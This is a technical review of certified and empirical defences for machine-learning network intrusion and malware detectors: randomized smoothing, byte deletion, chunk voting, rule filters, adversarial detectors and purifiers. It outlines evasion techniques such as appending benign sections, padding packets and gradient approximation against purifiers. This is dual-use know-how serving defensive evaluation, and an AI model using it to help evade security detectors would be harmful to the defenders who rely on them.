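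The largest advantage Li reports for adding noise only to the controllable features is 72 points. In that test, a LLaMA3 model on CIC-IDS-2018 scored 76% with noise on those features and 4% with noise on all features. However, the model had been trained only with the first kind of noise, and it abstained on 68% of flows when tested with the second. Compared with a model trained with noise on all features, the advantage shrinks to 19 points. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 does better with noise on all features, and that certificate also protects more features.

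Li tested the choice of features more directly by taking the models trained with noise on all features and certifying them on only some. Average certified accuracy was 70% for the controllable features and 72% for random sets of the same size. Restricting the noise therefore doesn't make certification easier in general. Choosing the controllable features is useful because the guarantee then concerns changes an attacker can make.

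The number of copies limits some of these results. For three of the four model and dataset pairs on CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021, the median certified radius was 0.456, the maximum that 200 copies allow. At least half of the votes that gave a certificate were therefore unanimous. A guarantee against a stronger attacker, who can change each of 14 features by 0.15, requires a radius of 0.56, which no flow could reach at this noise level. More noise (a larger σ) makes that radius possible, but at σ = 1 LLaMA3's certified accuracy fell to 67% even at the small radius of 0.05.

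The averages also obscure lower certified accuracy on benign traffic. On CIC-IDS-2018, certified accuracy averaged 82% over the three attack classes for LLaMA3 and 73% for Qwen3. Since each class had 40 test flows, the overall results imply only about 59% and 51% for benign traffic. Some of the remaining benign flows may have been labelled correctly but with too small a radius. An operator would still need a policy for abstentions, and flagging them all could produce far more false alarms than would be acceptable in deployment.

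### Ports, flags and protocols

Gaussian noise is designed for numerical quantities, so Li has to adapt it for features that are not quantities. Li clips each noisy value to its legal range and treats the clipping and any rounding as part of the classifier. This is mathematically sound because the theorem holds for any classifier, including one that first rounds its input.

The result is reasonable for packet counts. One packet is at most 0.0001 on Li's scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.05 covers a change of at least 500 packets. It is less suitable for ports, because neighbouring port numbers can serve unrelated purposes. The same radius covers about 3,277 port numbers on either side of the original, but not a move from port 80 to port 8080.

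TCP flags are either 0 or 1, so changing one takes a distance of 1. With σ at 0.25 and 200 copies, no certificate reaches half that distance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who changes a flag, although flags are among the features that Li considers directly controllable. Li nevertheless concludes that the certificate is conservative for flags, since an attacker within the certified radius can't change one. The three protocol values in RT-IoT2022 are 0.5 apart, so no certificate at this noise level covers a change of protocol either.

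Li also describes the scaling inconsistently, assuming a scale from 0 to 1 when discussing flags but reporting standardised features in the experiments. Changing a rarely set flag would be an even larger step on a standardised scale, because such a flag has a small standard deviation.

Li suggests noise designed for discrete values as the rigorous solution. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible basis for this. Its method derives one certificate for discrete and continuous changes made together, because separate certificates don't cover an attacker who combines them. The method was developed for models that take mixed inputs, such as images and text, so somebody would still have to adapt it to flags and packet counts.

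### Checking the guarantee with attacks

Li also attacked the smoothed models with examples made against a substitute XGBoost model. On CIC-IDS-2018, smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 16.0% to 8.6% when each controllable feature could change by up to 0.05, and from 19.1% to 8.6% when the limit was 0.15. On HIKARI-2021, the success rate fell from 4.0% to 1.6% at the smaller limit and from 4.7% to zero at the larger one. In each case, the share of flows that withstood the attack was higher than the certified accuracy.

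A valid guarantee should produce this result, but the result is weak evidence that the guarantee is valid. Li points out that the attack results include only flows that the model classified correctly, while certified accuracy counts every test flow. The attack and the certificate also measure distance differently. A stricter test would check whether any individual flow changes label within its own certified radius.

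The attack was probably weak. On HIKARI-2021, it did worse against the smoothed model at the larger limit than at the smaller one, which a thorough attack would not do. Li also describes it as PGD against XGBoost, which has no useful gradient, so the attack must have relied on some approximation.

Certification is also slow, and Li rules out using it in real time. Certifying each model on each dataset at three noise levels took one to two hours, which for the 160 flows from CIC-IDS-2018 is at most about 15 seconds per flow at each level. At these small radii, the extra computation needed to go from 200 copies to 1,000 raised certified accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

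A smaller model might reduce the computation much more. Smoothing also works for tree ensembles, and Li certified 74% of RT-IoT2022 flows with an XGBoost model that was not trained on noisy flows. The best language model reached 76% after training on four noisy copies of every flow.

### Certificates for wrong predictions

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the smoothed detector confidently labels an attack benign, the certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same after small changes to the attack.

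In an extreme example from Li's experiments, a LLaMA3 model trained on HIKARI-2021 classified flows from CIC-IDS-2018, using only the three classes that the datasets share. It labelled 33.3% of them correctly, no better than chance, but never abstained. Two thirds of the flows therefore received a wrong label together with a positive certified radius. Swapping the two datasets gave the same result. An operator couldn't have detected the failure from the votes, which looked as decisive as those of a working detector.

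On live traffic, the defender sees only the flow that arrives, which the attacker may already have altered. Suppose the smoothed detector labels this flow benign with a certified radius of 0.4. If the attacker's change was smaller than 0.4 and within the threat model, the detector would have labelled the original flow benign too. The certificate therefore rules out that such a change hid an attack the detector would otherwise have caught. It does not rule out an attack that the detector would have missed without the change.

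The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong for each flow, because it depends on random copies. With α at 0.001, an operator who certifies a million flows should expect up to 1,000 invalid certificates.

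## What can be guaranteed for byte sequences?

Gaussian noise would turn a program's bytes into values that aren't bytes, so a certificate for a byte-level classifier needs random or systematic changes that produce valid byte sequences. One approach deletes bytes at random throughout the file. Another, whose guarantees cover very different attacks, cuts the file into chunks and classifies each separately.

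### Deleting bytes at random

RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, certifies a file in four steps:

1. It copies the file and deletes each byte with probability p, independently of the others. The remaining bytes keep their order and close up.
2. A MalConv network, trained on such shortened copies, labels the copy malicious or benign.
3. RS-Del repeats this for 1,000 copies and takes a vote.
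4. It labels another 4,000 copies and converts a lower bound on the winning share, with 95% confidence, into a certified radius.

When p is 0.995, only about 167 bytes of the 33,334-byte program from EMBER remain in each copy, and the selection differs between copies. One of MalConv's 500-byte windows, which normally covers 1.5% of this program, then covers all the remaining bytes.

The radius is an edit distance, so it covers any mixture of up to that many insertions, deletions and substitutions. Most files within the radius would not run, but including them only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. Testing every file within 128 edits would take more than 10^308 queries. RS-Del works only for static detectors, since a program with missing bytes generally can't run.

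### Why deletions are enough

Deleting bytes at random is enough to give a guarantee against insertions, because two files that differ by a few edits then produce nearly the same mixture of randomly altered copies, which is all the guarantee requires.

Suppose an attacker changes PACKET to POCKET. Their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both, is PCKET. If the random deletions remove the A from PACKET or the O from POCKET, the rest is a randomly shortened PCKET, with the same probabilities for both words. The classifier reads only the shortened copy, so it votes identically in these cases. They make up a share p of the copies of each word. Only copies that keep the A or the O can change the result.

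With r substitutions, all the changed bytes disappear from a copy with probability p^r. Let μ be the share of the original file's copies that the network labels malicious, and μ' the same share for the altered file. In the worst case, every copy of the original that kept a replaced byte counted as malicious, and every copy of the altered file that keeps a new byte counts as benign. The malicious share then falls by 1 − p^r:

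$$\mu' \ge \mu - 1 + p^r$$

The file remains flagged as long as μ' is at least the threshold ν, which is normally 0.5. This holds if p^r is at least 1 + ν − μ. Taking logarithms, and dividing by log p, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the certified radius:

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Insertions weaken the guarantee less than substitutions do. If the attacker changes PACKET to XPACKET, the common subsequence is the whole original word, so only copies of the altered word can contain anything new, and μ' is at least p^r μ. Deletions weaken it even less, because every copy of the shortened file could also have come from the original. If all 4,000 copies agree and p is 0.995, the formula for deletions alone certifies about 1,300 deletions, compared with 137 edits of any kind. The general formula covers any mixture of edits by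 treating them all as substitutions.

### A ceiling that no classifier can raise

The largest possible μ is 1, which reduces the formula to log ν / log p. With the threshold ν at 0.5 and p at 0.995, this is 138.3, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most 138 bytes. This ceiling depends only on ν and p, so a perfect detector has the same ceiling as one that labels every file malicious.

A better proof can't always extend the guarantee to more changed bytes. Suppose a file doesn't contain the byte value 255, and the network labels a copy benign if and only if the copy contains that value. Every copy of the original file is then labelled malicious. If an attacker overwrites 139 bytes with 255, only 49.8% of the copies lose all 139, so most copies are labelled benign and the file is too.

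When p is close to 1, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so a larger radius requires copies with fewer bytes. To certify a million bytes, p must be so high that a copy keeps only 0.69 bytes per megabyte on average, which would leave half the copies of a one-megabyte program empty. By the same arithmetic, for RS-Del to certify edits amounting to 1% of a file, its network has to recognise malware from about 69 bytes, and for 10%, from about seven.

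### How much accuracy the radius costs

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on Sleipnir2, a dataset with about 13,900 test files. They set the network's threshold to give 0.5% false positives on those files. An undefended MalConv reached 98.9% accuracy.

| Deletion probability | Bytes left of the EMBER program | Ceiling, bytes | Median radius, bytes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
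| 90% | 3,333 | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 97% | 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 333 | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 167 | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

At a deletion probability of 99.5%, RS-Del correctly labelled and certified 91% of the files at a radius of 128 bytes. The median radius was 137 bytes, the most that 4,000 copies allow even when the network gives them all the same label. On at least half the files, then, no more than about six copies can have received a different label. Because the median radius is already at its maximum, a better network would hardly increase it.

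Surprisingly, a network can recognise malware from 0.5% of its bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals, such as file size and byte frequencies, survive deletion, or that the same signal occurs in many places. The detector may rely heavily on size and byte frequencies, which an attacker can change by adding content.

The dataset may also be easy. Its malware came from a public repository, and its benign files came from one Windows 7 installation with about 300 extra packages. On VTFeed, which Huang and colleagues took from two weeks of files submitted to VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at a median radius of 22 bytes and to 86.9% at 68 bytes. The paper's text gives the loss on VTFeed as at most 7%, but its table shows a loss of 12 points. The paper reports no VTFeed result at 99.5%, so the 91% figure applies only to the easier dataset.

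Byte ablation, the closest earlier method to RS-Del, replaces a random selection of bytes with a special symbol instead of deleting them, and it certifies robustness only to substitutions. RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius when the two methods deleted or masked the same share of bytes, even though its guarantee also covers insertions and deletions.

Part of deletion's advantage over ablation is mathematical. Suppose a ten-byte file has two substitutions and each method hides half the bytes on average. Deletion drops each byte independently, so it removes both changed bytes with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Ablation hides exactly five of the ten, so it covers both with probability 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. This difference almost vanishes on a file of thousands of bytes, so it can't explain much of the measured gap. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network learned less well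 from files made up mostly of the special symbol.

RS-Del can also delete whole machine instructions, which a disassembler identifies, while still deleting bytes outside the code individually. One edit can then replace an entire instruction of several bytes. At 99.5% deletion, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was again 137, now counted in instructions and non-code bytes. The guarantee covers more bytes when the attacker edits code, but it depends on how the disassembler divides the altered file. Inserting one byte can change how the disassembler reads the bytes that follow, so a single-byte edit may count as several instruction edits.

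### Flagging a file on fewer votes

A defender can give up certified radius on benign files, which attackers rarely want flagged, to gain it on malicious ones. RS-Del does this by lowering ν, the share of malicious votes needed to flag a file. To keep false positives at about 0.5%, Huang and colleagues made the network stricter about calling an individual copy malicious. These results are for 99.5% deletion on Sleipnir2:

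| Malicious votes needed | Ceiling for malware, bytes | Median for malware, bytes | Median for benign files, bytes | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 137 | 137 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 459 | 455 | 20 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 597 | 578 | 10 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 918 | 582 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 1,057 | 506 | 0 | 6.9% |

Lowering the threshold to 5% quadruples the median radius for malicious files without increasing the share of malware missed. Below 5%, the ceiling on the radius keeps rising but the median doesn't, probably because the stricter network labels more copies of malicious files benign, which offsets the higher ceiling. Even the largest of these medians is far below the thousands of bytes that many attacks change.

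### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate treats short and long inputs alike, although a long input has more to spare. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length |x|:

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

Above a certain length, each copy keeps about k elements on average, however long the input is. The value of k is chosen so that an input of average length has the same deletion rate as under the fixed method. If the minimum rate is 90% and the average length is 200 words, k is 20. Each copy of a 1,000-word text then loses 98% of its words on average, which raises the maximum number of edits the guarantee can cover from 6 to 34.

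The proof becomes harder because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length, and therefore the deletion rate. Copies of the original and altered texts no longer follow the same distribution, even when all the edited words have been deleted. AdaptDel groups the copies by how many words they keep and calculates which distribution of votes across these groups would most favour the attacker. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts inputs into groups by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group.

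Compared with existing methods, including fixed-rate deletion, the two versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The abstract instead highlights an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of sequences that a certificate covers. For byte sequences, each additional edit in the radius multiplies this number by at least about 255, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to at most about a dozen more edits.

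All four test datasets contain text: Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, SpamAssassin emails and LUN news articles. The gains were largest for long inputs, so the idea is attractive for programs, whose sizes vary widely. If a detector could recognise a 2 MB program from only 167 remaining bytes, the same number that remain of the EMBER program, the ceiling would rise from 138 bytes to about 8,700. But a small piece of malicious code in a large, otherwise harmless program would rarely survive such heavy deletion.

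### Attacks beyond the radius

Huang and colleagues also attacked RS-Del directly. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts evaded detection. The table shows success rates in percent, first against the undefended network and then against RS-Del.

| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
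|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields that don't affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6 → 0 | 1.0 → 0 |
| The old DOS header | 58 bytes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Position of code (Disp, white-box) | 17.2 KB | 73.8 → 56.7 | 94.1 → 74.5 |
| Unused space and overlay (Slack) | 34.7 KB | 57.9 → 85.3 | 96.0 → 43.9 |
| Added sections from benign files (GAMMA) | 2.1 MB | 99.2 → 54.1 | 76.2 → 100 |

The two header attacks change few enough bytes to fit within the certificate size reported at 99.5% deletion, but they almost never fooled even the undefended network. The attacks that did fool it change at least a hundred times as many bytes as RS-Del can certify with a 50% vote threshold. These tests used a deletion rate of 97%, which certifies at most 22 bytes, so they don't show how the 99.5% version would perform.

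RS-Del gave almost no protection against GAMMA on Sleipnir2, although it appeared to help when GAMMA attacked it directly. The direct attack evaded RS-Del 54.1% of the time, but when Huang and colleagues gave RS-Del the files that GAMMA had made against the undefended network, 99.6% evaded it. The lower figure therefore reflects a poor search by the direct attack. Huang and colleagues think that Slack and GAMMA add enough content to drown out the malicious signal, much as spammers add harmless words to an email.

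In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) object that a radius of 128 bytes is too small, since leading attacks usually change thousands of bytes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that certifying against such attacks remains an open problem. They justify the size of their radius with results from YARA, a tool that matches files against hand-written rules. In a sample of files, 83% of rule matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. This shows that small edits can defeat signatures, but attacks on neural networks need not be that small.

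### Counting votes by chunk

Gibert and colleagues use de-randomized smoothing, which replaces random copies with a fixed division of the file. Their detector cuts a program into consecutive chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, classifies each independently, and returns the majority label, counting a tie as malicious. Because the detector classifies every chunk, the certificate has no sampling error. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes an earlier detector, DRSM, that applied the same principle to MalConv.

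The guarantee comes from counting how many chunks an attacker can touch. A contiguous patch of s bytes that overwrites existing content can overlap at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{s}{z} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks of size z, where the extra one allows for a patch that starts in the middle of a chunk. Each chunk that switches from malicious to benign removes one vote from one side and adds one to the other. The file therefore stays flagged if malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ. Appended content adds benign votes without removing malicious ones, so a lead of Δ is enough if the new content starts on a chunk boundary.

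For example, a 5,120-byte program has ten chunks of 512 bytes, nine of which the detector labels malicious. The worst outcomes are:

| Change | Malicious votes | Benign votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | Malicious |
| Overwrite 1,536 bytes, touching four chunks | 5 | 5 | Malicious, by the tie rule |
| Overwrite 2,048 bytes, touching five chunks | 4 | 6 | Benign |
| Append 4,096 bytes, filling eight chunks | 9 | 8 + 1 | Malicious, by the tie rule |
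| Append 4,608 bytes, filling nine chunks | 9 | 9 + 1 | Benign |

If the last chunk is only partly full, appended bytes can also flip that chunk's vote. Suppose the program has 5,000 bytes and the same votes, with a malicious last chunk. Appending 3,584 bytes can then produce eight malicious and nine benign votes. The theorem by Gibert and colleagues would certify this case because Δ and the lead are both 8. The required lead should therefore be one vote larger.

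Inserting content before the end causes a bigger problem, because it shifts all later bytes across the chunk boundaries. The detector therefore first pads the headers and every section with zeros until each fills a whole number of chunks. Content inserted between sections then leaves the other chunks unchanged. The padding also fixes the problem with partly full chunks, unless the program already has an overlay. It doesn't help when an attacker inserts bytes inside a section and shifts the rest of that section.

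### Larger edits of fewer kinds

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs. They used files of up to 1 MB and tested on newer files than they trained on. With 512-byte chunks, the defended MalConv was 96.1% accurate without an attack, compared with 97.0% for the undefended network. Its certified accuracy was 93.5% against a patch covering 10% of the file and 62.5% against one covering 40%. Against inserted content, its certified accuracy was 85.6% when the insertion was half the size of the file and 43.1% when it was 90% of the size. For the EMBER program, a 10% patch is 3,333 bytes, about 24 times RS-Del's ceiling at 99.5% deletion.

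These detectors did not have to meet a fixed false positive rate. The chunk version of MalConv detected 96.8% of a sample of 500 malicious files. If the sample is typical and the two classes are about equal in size, this detection rate and the model's overall accuracy imply that it flagged roughly 5% of benign files, around ten times the rate that Huang and colleagues allowed.

Gibert and colleagues then attacked those 500 files with a genetic search. The table shows the percentage that each version of MalConv detected and the percentage that the chunk certificate covers for changes of that size.

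| Attack | Undefended | Random deletion | Chunk votes | Certified by chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – |
| 10,000 bytes in unused space and at the end | 85.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Added sections from benign files (GAMMA) | 26.2 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Content in enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
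| All of these methods together | 33.0 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

The random deletion column is not a fair test of RS-Del. Gibert and colleagues deleted 3% of the bytes and described this as the original setting, but Huang and colleagues deleted 97% and kept 3% in their attack tests. At a deletion rate of 3%, the certified radius is zero. The comparison with the undefended network is sound, and chunk voting resists these attacks much better than that network does.

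The certified figures must be corrected for attacks that add or move sections. The theorem assumes that the altered file differs only in the inserted content, but a new section also needs an entry in the header. The vote on the chunk containing the header can therefore change too, so the lead of malicious votes over benign ones must be at least two votes larger than the theorem requires.

Smaller chunks generally give stronger certificates, because each chunk casts one vote and an attacker must change more votes when there are more chunks. A 10,000-byte program has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, and a short patch across one boundary can flip two of the three votes. When Gibert and colleagues reduced the chunk size from 2,048 to 512 bytes in MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv, certified accuracy against GAMMA rose from 84.4% to 92.0%. But no chunk contains the program's overall structure,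 and a malicious program made mostly of harmless code may be classified as harmless even if nobody has altered it.

Huang and colleagues criticise the patch model behind DRSM because many published attacks change bytes in more than one contiguous block. Gibert and colleagues can add up the Δ of several patches, but the sum grows quickly when the edits are scattered. The following table shows the results of both methods for the EMBER program under the best conditions, which are a unanimous vote at 99.5% deletion for RS-Del and all 66 chunks classified as malicious for chunk voting.

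| Change | RS-Del | Chunk votes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one byte in every chunk | Certified | Not certified |
| Insert one byte in the middle of a section | Certified | Not covered by the theorem |
| Overwrite a block of 10,000 bytes | Not certified | Certified |
| Append 10,000 bytes | Not certified | Certified |
| Append 100,000 bytes | Not certified | Not certified |

Chunk voting better answers the objection about large attacks, as long as the attacker adds content in a few blocks. But certified accuracy falls to zero when a patch covers half the file or an insertion matches the file's size, because that many changed chunks could overturn even a unanimous vote. Overwriting half a program would usually break it, but an attacker can easily double its size by appending content. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and in their test, detection fell considerably once the added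 benign content was at least as large as the original program.

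## Can altered inputs be detected or cleaned before classification?

A defender who does not want to retrain a working classifier, or run it thousands of times per input, can leave it unchanged and screen its inputs instead. The screen either rejects inputs that look altered or tries to undo the alteration. But an attacker who learns about the screen can look for inputs that get past both the screen and the classifier.

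### Attacks that take the defence into account

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If a defender tests a filter only with examples made against the classifier behind it, the test covers only attackers who don't know the filter exists.

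Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until someone attacked them in this way. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Many of these methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose inventors claimed, without proof, that they could withstand attackers with full knowledge. They broke six completely and one partially. All seven masked their gradients, while the two that survived were forms of adversarial training. One of the broken methods, LID, detects adversarial examples from an input's distances to its neighbours. An adaptive attack by LID's inventors had failed to break it, but LID missed examples that the classifier got wrong with high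 confidence.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen of these defences, including several detectors, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. An adaptive test is therefore convincing only if the attack is well designed, and none of the network defences below has passed such a test.

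### Rejecting records that break the rules

The simplest screen checks the relations between features. It rejects a flow record whose minimum packet length exceeds its mean, or whose byte rate doesn't equal its total bytes divided by its duration. This stops most attacks copied from image research, because they change each feature separately and usually break these relations.

The rules might still help indirectly by leaving the attacker fewer ways to alter a record. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) tested this with rules learned from data. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that any real record breaks. Suppose the data contain only SSH and DNS traffic over TCP, and DNS and NTP traffic over UDP. The algorithm would keep the rules that TCP flows must carry SSH or DNS and that UDP flows must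 carry DNS or NTP. A record of SSH over UDP would be invalid.

In the experiments, each rule could specify only one value, or one range of values, per feature. This makes the rules as permissive as the method allows, which favours the attacker. This restriction would leave no rules in the small example, but the algorithm still found 5,330 in NSL-KDD, an old intrusion detection dataset, and 1,995 in a dataset of phishing websites.

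After more than ten steps, at least 60% of PGD's examples broke these rules on both datasets, and the highest share was 82%. Sheatsley and colleagues then used a solver to repair the invalid examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. Many of the repaired examples no longer fooled the classifier, and enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy on the phishing data. But this figure counts every example the solver couldn't repair as correctly classified. On the phishing data, that was about 40% of PGD's examples, so a better repair method might reduce the gain.

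An attack designed with the rules in mind changes only the most influential feature at each step, so it disturbs fewer relations. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. A filter based on these rules would therefore stop very few of this attack's examples.

Constraints make the search for adversarial inputs harder but don't always stop it. When Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the constraints at every step, the attack sometimes got stuck in small, isolated regions of valid records. They conclude that constrained data are naturally more robust than images. But the genetic search still succeeded against TabNet on Simonetto and colleagues' botnet data.

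Learned rules also cause false alarms, because they describe the training data rather than everything a network allows. Rules learned from the training records alone rejected 1.7% of the ordinary test records in NSL-KDD and 0.45% of those in the phishing data. The first figure exceeds the 1% false positive rate that Zaro allowed for flow detectors, even before counting the classifier's own false alarms. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of features, so Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11 to make the method practical, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

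### Detecting altered records

A separate detector looks for signs of tampering in records that may satisfy every written rule. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, combine three such signs into a suspicion score:

$$s(x) = \alpha H(x) + \beta D(x) + \gamma A(x)$$

H measures how uncertain an ensemble of six classifiers is about the record, and D measures how much the six disagree. A is the record's distance from benign training traffic, adjusted for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. AMDS first uses A to predict which of two broad kinds of attack is present, then calculates the score with weights learned for that kind.

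Olukola and Rahimi tested AMDS on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with seven attacks, none of which had to produce valid flows. They report an average area under the ROC curve of 0.942 and set the threshold for 10% false positives. The table gives more detailed results for three of these attacks and for two adaptive attacks. Its last two columns show the percentage accuracy of the ordinary ensemble and of AMDS.

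| Attack | Area under the ROC curve | Records flagged as altered | Ordinary ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.943 | 2.4% | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 0.943 | 1.8% | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| PGD, L_2 | 0.885 | 14.0% | 83.4 | 80.5 |
| Adaptive, random search | – | 5.0% | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Adaptive, approximate gradients | – | 3.1% | 95.8 | 94.4 |

At a threshold that flags 10% of unaltered traffic, AMDS flagged fewer than 10% of altered records in four of the five attacks, which is worse than choosing records at random. The first two rows are also inconsistent, because a detector that catches only 2.4% of altered records at 10% false positives can't have an area under the ROC curve above about 0.90. One possible explanation is that AMDS passes records without scoring them when the ensemble is confident and its members agree, which happened for 76.5% of records.

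Under all five attacks, the ensemble was more accurate without AMDS. The overall improvement that Olukola and Rahimi report comes from two other tests, which add random noise or a fixed offset to every feature. With AMDS, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8% on the noisy records and from 49.1% to 55.2% on the shifted ones. Neither the noise nor the offset is designed to fool the classifier, so these tests measure tolerance of corrupted data more than resistance to an attacker.

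The two adaptive attacks tried to lower the suspicion score while keeping the record misclassified, but neither lowered it. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the three signs may place conflicting demands on the attacker, but the attacks may simply have been poor. They acknowledge that testing two variants doesn't guarantee robustness. AMDS kept 94.4% accuracy under the stronger variant, but this is little evidence that the defence helps, because the ordinary ensemble kept 95.8%.

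*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) instead trains a system, AR-NIDS, to label each flow normal, attack or adversarial using an ensemble of boosted trees. A second classifier then identifies the method used to alter the adversarial flows. AR-NIDS replaces the original classifier, but it also relies on altered records leaving recognisable traces.

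Alatawi's experiment used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several intrusion datasets. Alatawi ran eight attacks against a substitute neural network and used about 821,000 of the resulting records for training and 205,000 for testing. On average, 3% of the altered test records passed as normal. Seven of the attacks never succeeded, while ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, succeeded 27% of the time. The paper reports the average success rate against the undefended models as 41% in the abstract and 56% in the results section.

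Alatawi doesn't report a false positive rate. With a balanced accuracy of 0.98 (the average detection rate over the three classes), up to about 5% of normal flows could be flagged.

The low success rate applies only to attacks the detector was trained on. The training and test records came from the same eight attacks, run with the same settings against the same substitute network. The second classifier identified the correct attack 97% of the time, so each attack must leave a distinctive pattern. Some of these patterns may be values that no real flow could have, since the attacks altered feature tables without regard to the underlying packets. Alatawi acknowledges these limits and calls the result empirical robustness to the tested attacks. No attack in the study was designed to avoid the adversarial label, so AR-NIDS has not been tested against an adaptive attack.

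Other detectors examine the internal activations of a neural-network classifier. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, describe one that learns to distinguish altered from unaltered flows this way. They warn that an attacker could manipulate the activations too. Tramèr and colleagues attacked several image defences by altering an input until its activations at some layer matched those of a genuine input from another class.

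The same idea limits any screen that reads only flow records. If an attack can work while producing the same record as some benign flow, the screen must pass both or reject both.

### Cleaning an altered record

Purification tries to remove the alteration before the classifier reads the input. It uses a generative model that has learned what normal data look like, such as a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. The purifier adds enough random noise to mask a small alteration, then uses the model to turn the noisy input back into normal-looking data. Olukola and Rahimi cite 2024 work by Merzouk and colleagues that applies this method to network intrusion detection.

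Two of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked were purifiers built on other generative models. PixelDefend searches near the input for the most probable image. Its inventors had ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradient would vanish on its way back through the purifier, and because the computation would take too long. Athalye and colleagues got around both problems with an approximation:

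$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

A purifier cleans an input before classification. Because it changes the input only slightly, an attacker can run the real purifier to get a prediction but leave the purifier out when calculating the gradient. This attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN purifies an input by replacing it with the closest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified digits that the generator could produce, which a perfect purifier would return unchanged. The actual purifier makes errors that change these digits, and this partly protected the defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore needed the gradient approximation here too, and the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

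Cleaning can aim to recover the cat from an altered photograph, but a flow record of padded packets contains no error to remove. The padding is part of the traffic, and the record describes that traffic correctly.

Suppose the attacker pads the ten-packet flow so that its mean packet length rises from 400 to 420 bytes, and the detector labels it benign. The purifier might return a record with a mean of 400 and a total of 4,000 bytes, which happens to match the original attack, or one with a mean of 440 and a total of 4,400 bytes. Both records look like real flows, but neither describes the 4,200 bytes the attacker sent. Recalculating the dependent fields would make a record consistent, but it can't be used to work out what the flow would have looked like without the padding.

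The choice between the two records may also favour the attacker. Most traffic is benign, so a purifier that looks for the most probable nearby record will tend to move an ambiguous flow towards benign traffic, and one trained only on benign flows will tend to do so even more. A purifier could also turn an unusual but harmless flow into one that the classifier flags, and an analyst who checked the alert would find no such traffic in the packet capture.

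ARGAN-IDS, which Ennaji and colleagues also describe, shows how this could happen. It protects KitNET, an anomaly detector that flags flows it can't reconstruct well, by rebuilding altered records to look more benign. But KitNET relies on malicious flows looking unusual, so making them look more benign could cause it to miss them. The study used the fast gradient sign method to attack KitNET and ignored the relations between features, so it tested neither valid traffic nor an attacker who knew about the purifier.

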